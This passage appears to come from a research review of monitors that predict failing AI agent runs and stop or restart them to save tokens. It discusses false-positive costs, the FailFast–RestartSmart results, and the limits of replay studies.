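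Stopping a promising attempt by mistake can also reduce the chance of success. Bulut examined 13 long solutions by a model with 3 billion parameters, in which at least six of eight continuations from the last tested prefix had succeeded. For nine of them, Bulut could compare continuing with restarting at the same total number of tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine, by a median of 0.31. Bulut selected these prefixes for their high success rates, so the result shows how much a false alarm can reduce success, not how much continuing an average attempt helps.

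FailFast–RestartSmart reports a better outcome, with 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a false-positive rate of 5%. If that rate is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake, successes per token would rise by about 11% to 19%, even if none of those runs succeeded on a restart. Part of such a saving can come from detecting task difficulty. A monitor that stops every run at a task the agent never solves saves tokens and loses no successes, although its within-task AUROC is 0.5. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to spend less, but a difficulty estimate made before the run would save more, since the agent would never start.

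The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 come from one replay study and depend on its tasks, budgets and costs. The simulated monitors act once, after five turns, so the study does not cover a monitor that waits for stronger evidence. For a stopped run, the study counts only the tokens already used, which favours stopping. But the score counts only tasks solved, so it leaves out the benefit of preventing a failing agent from doing damage or of handing a task to a person in time. Replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a warning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a live study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a critic predicted failures well but still lowered the success rate when its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.
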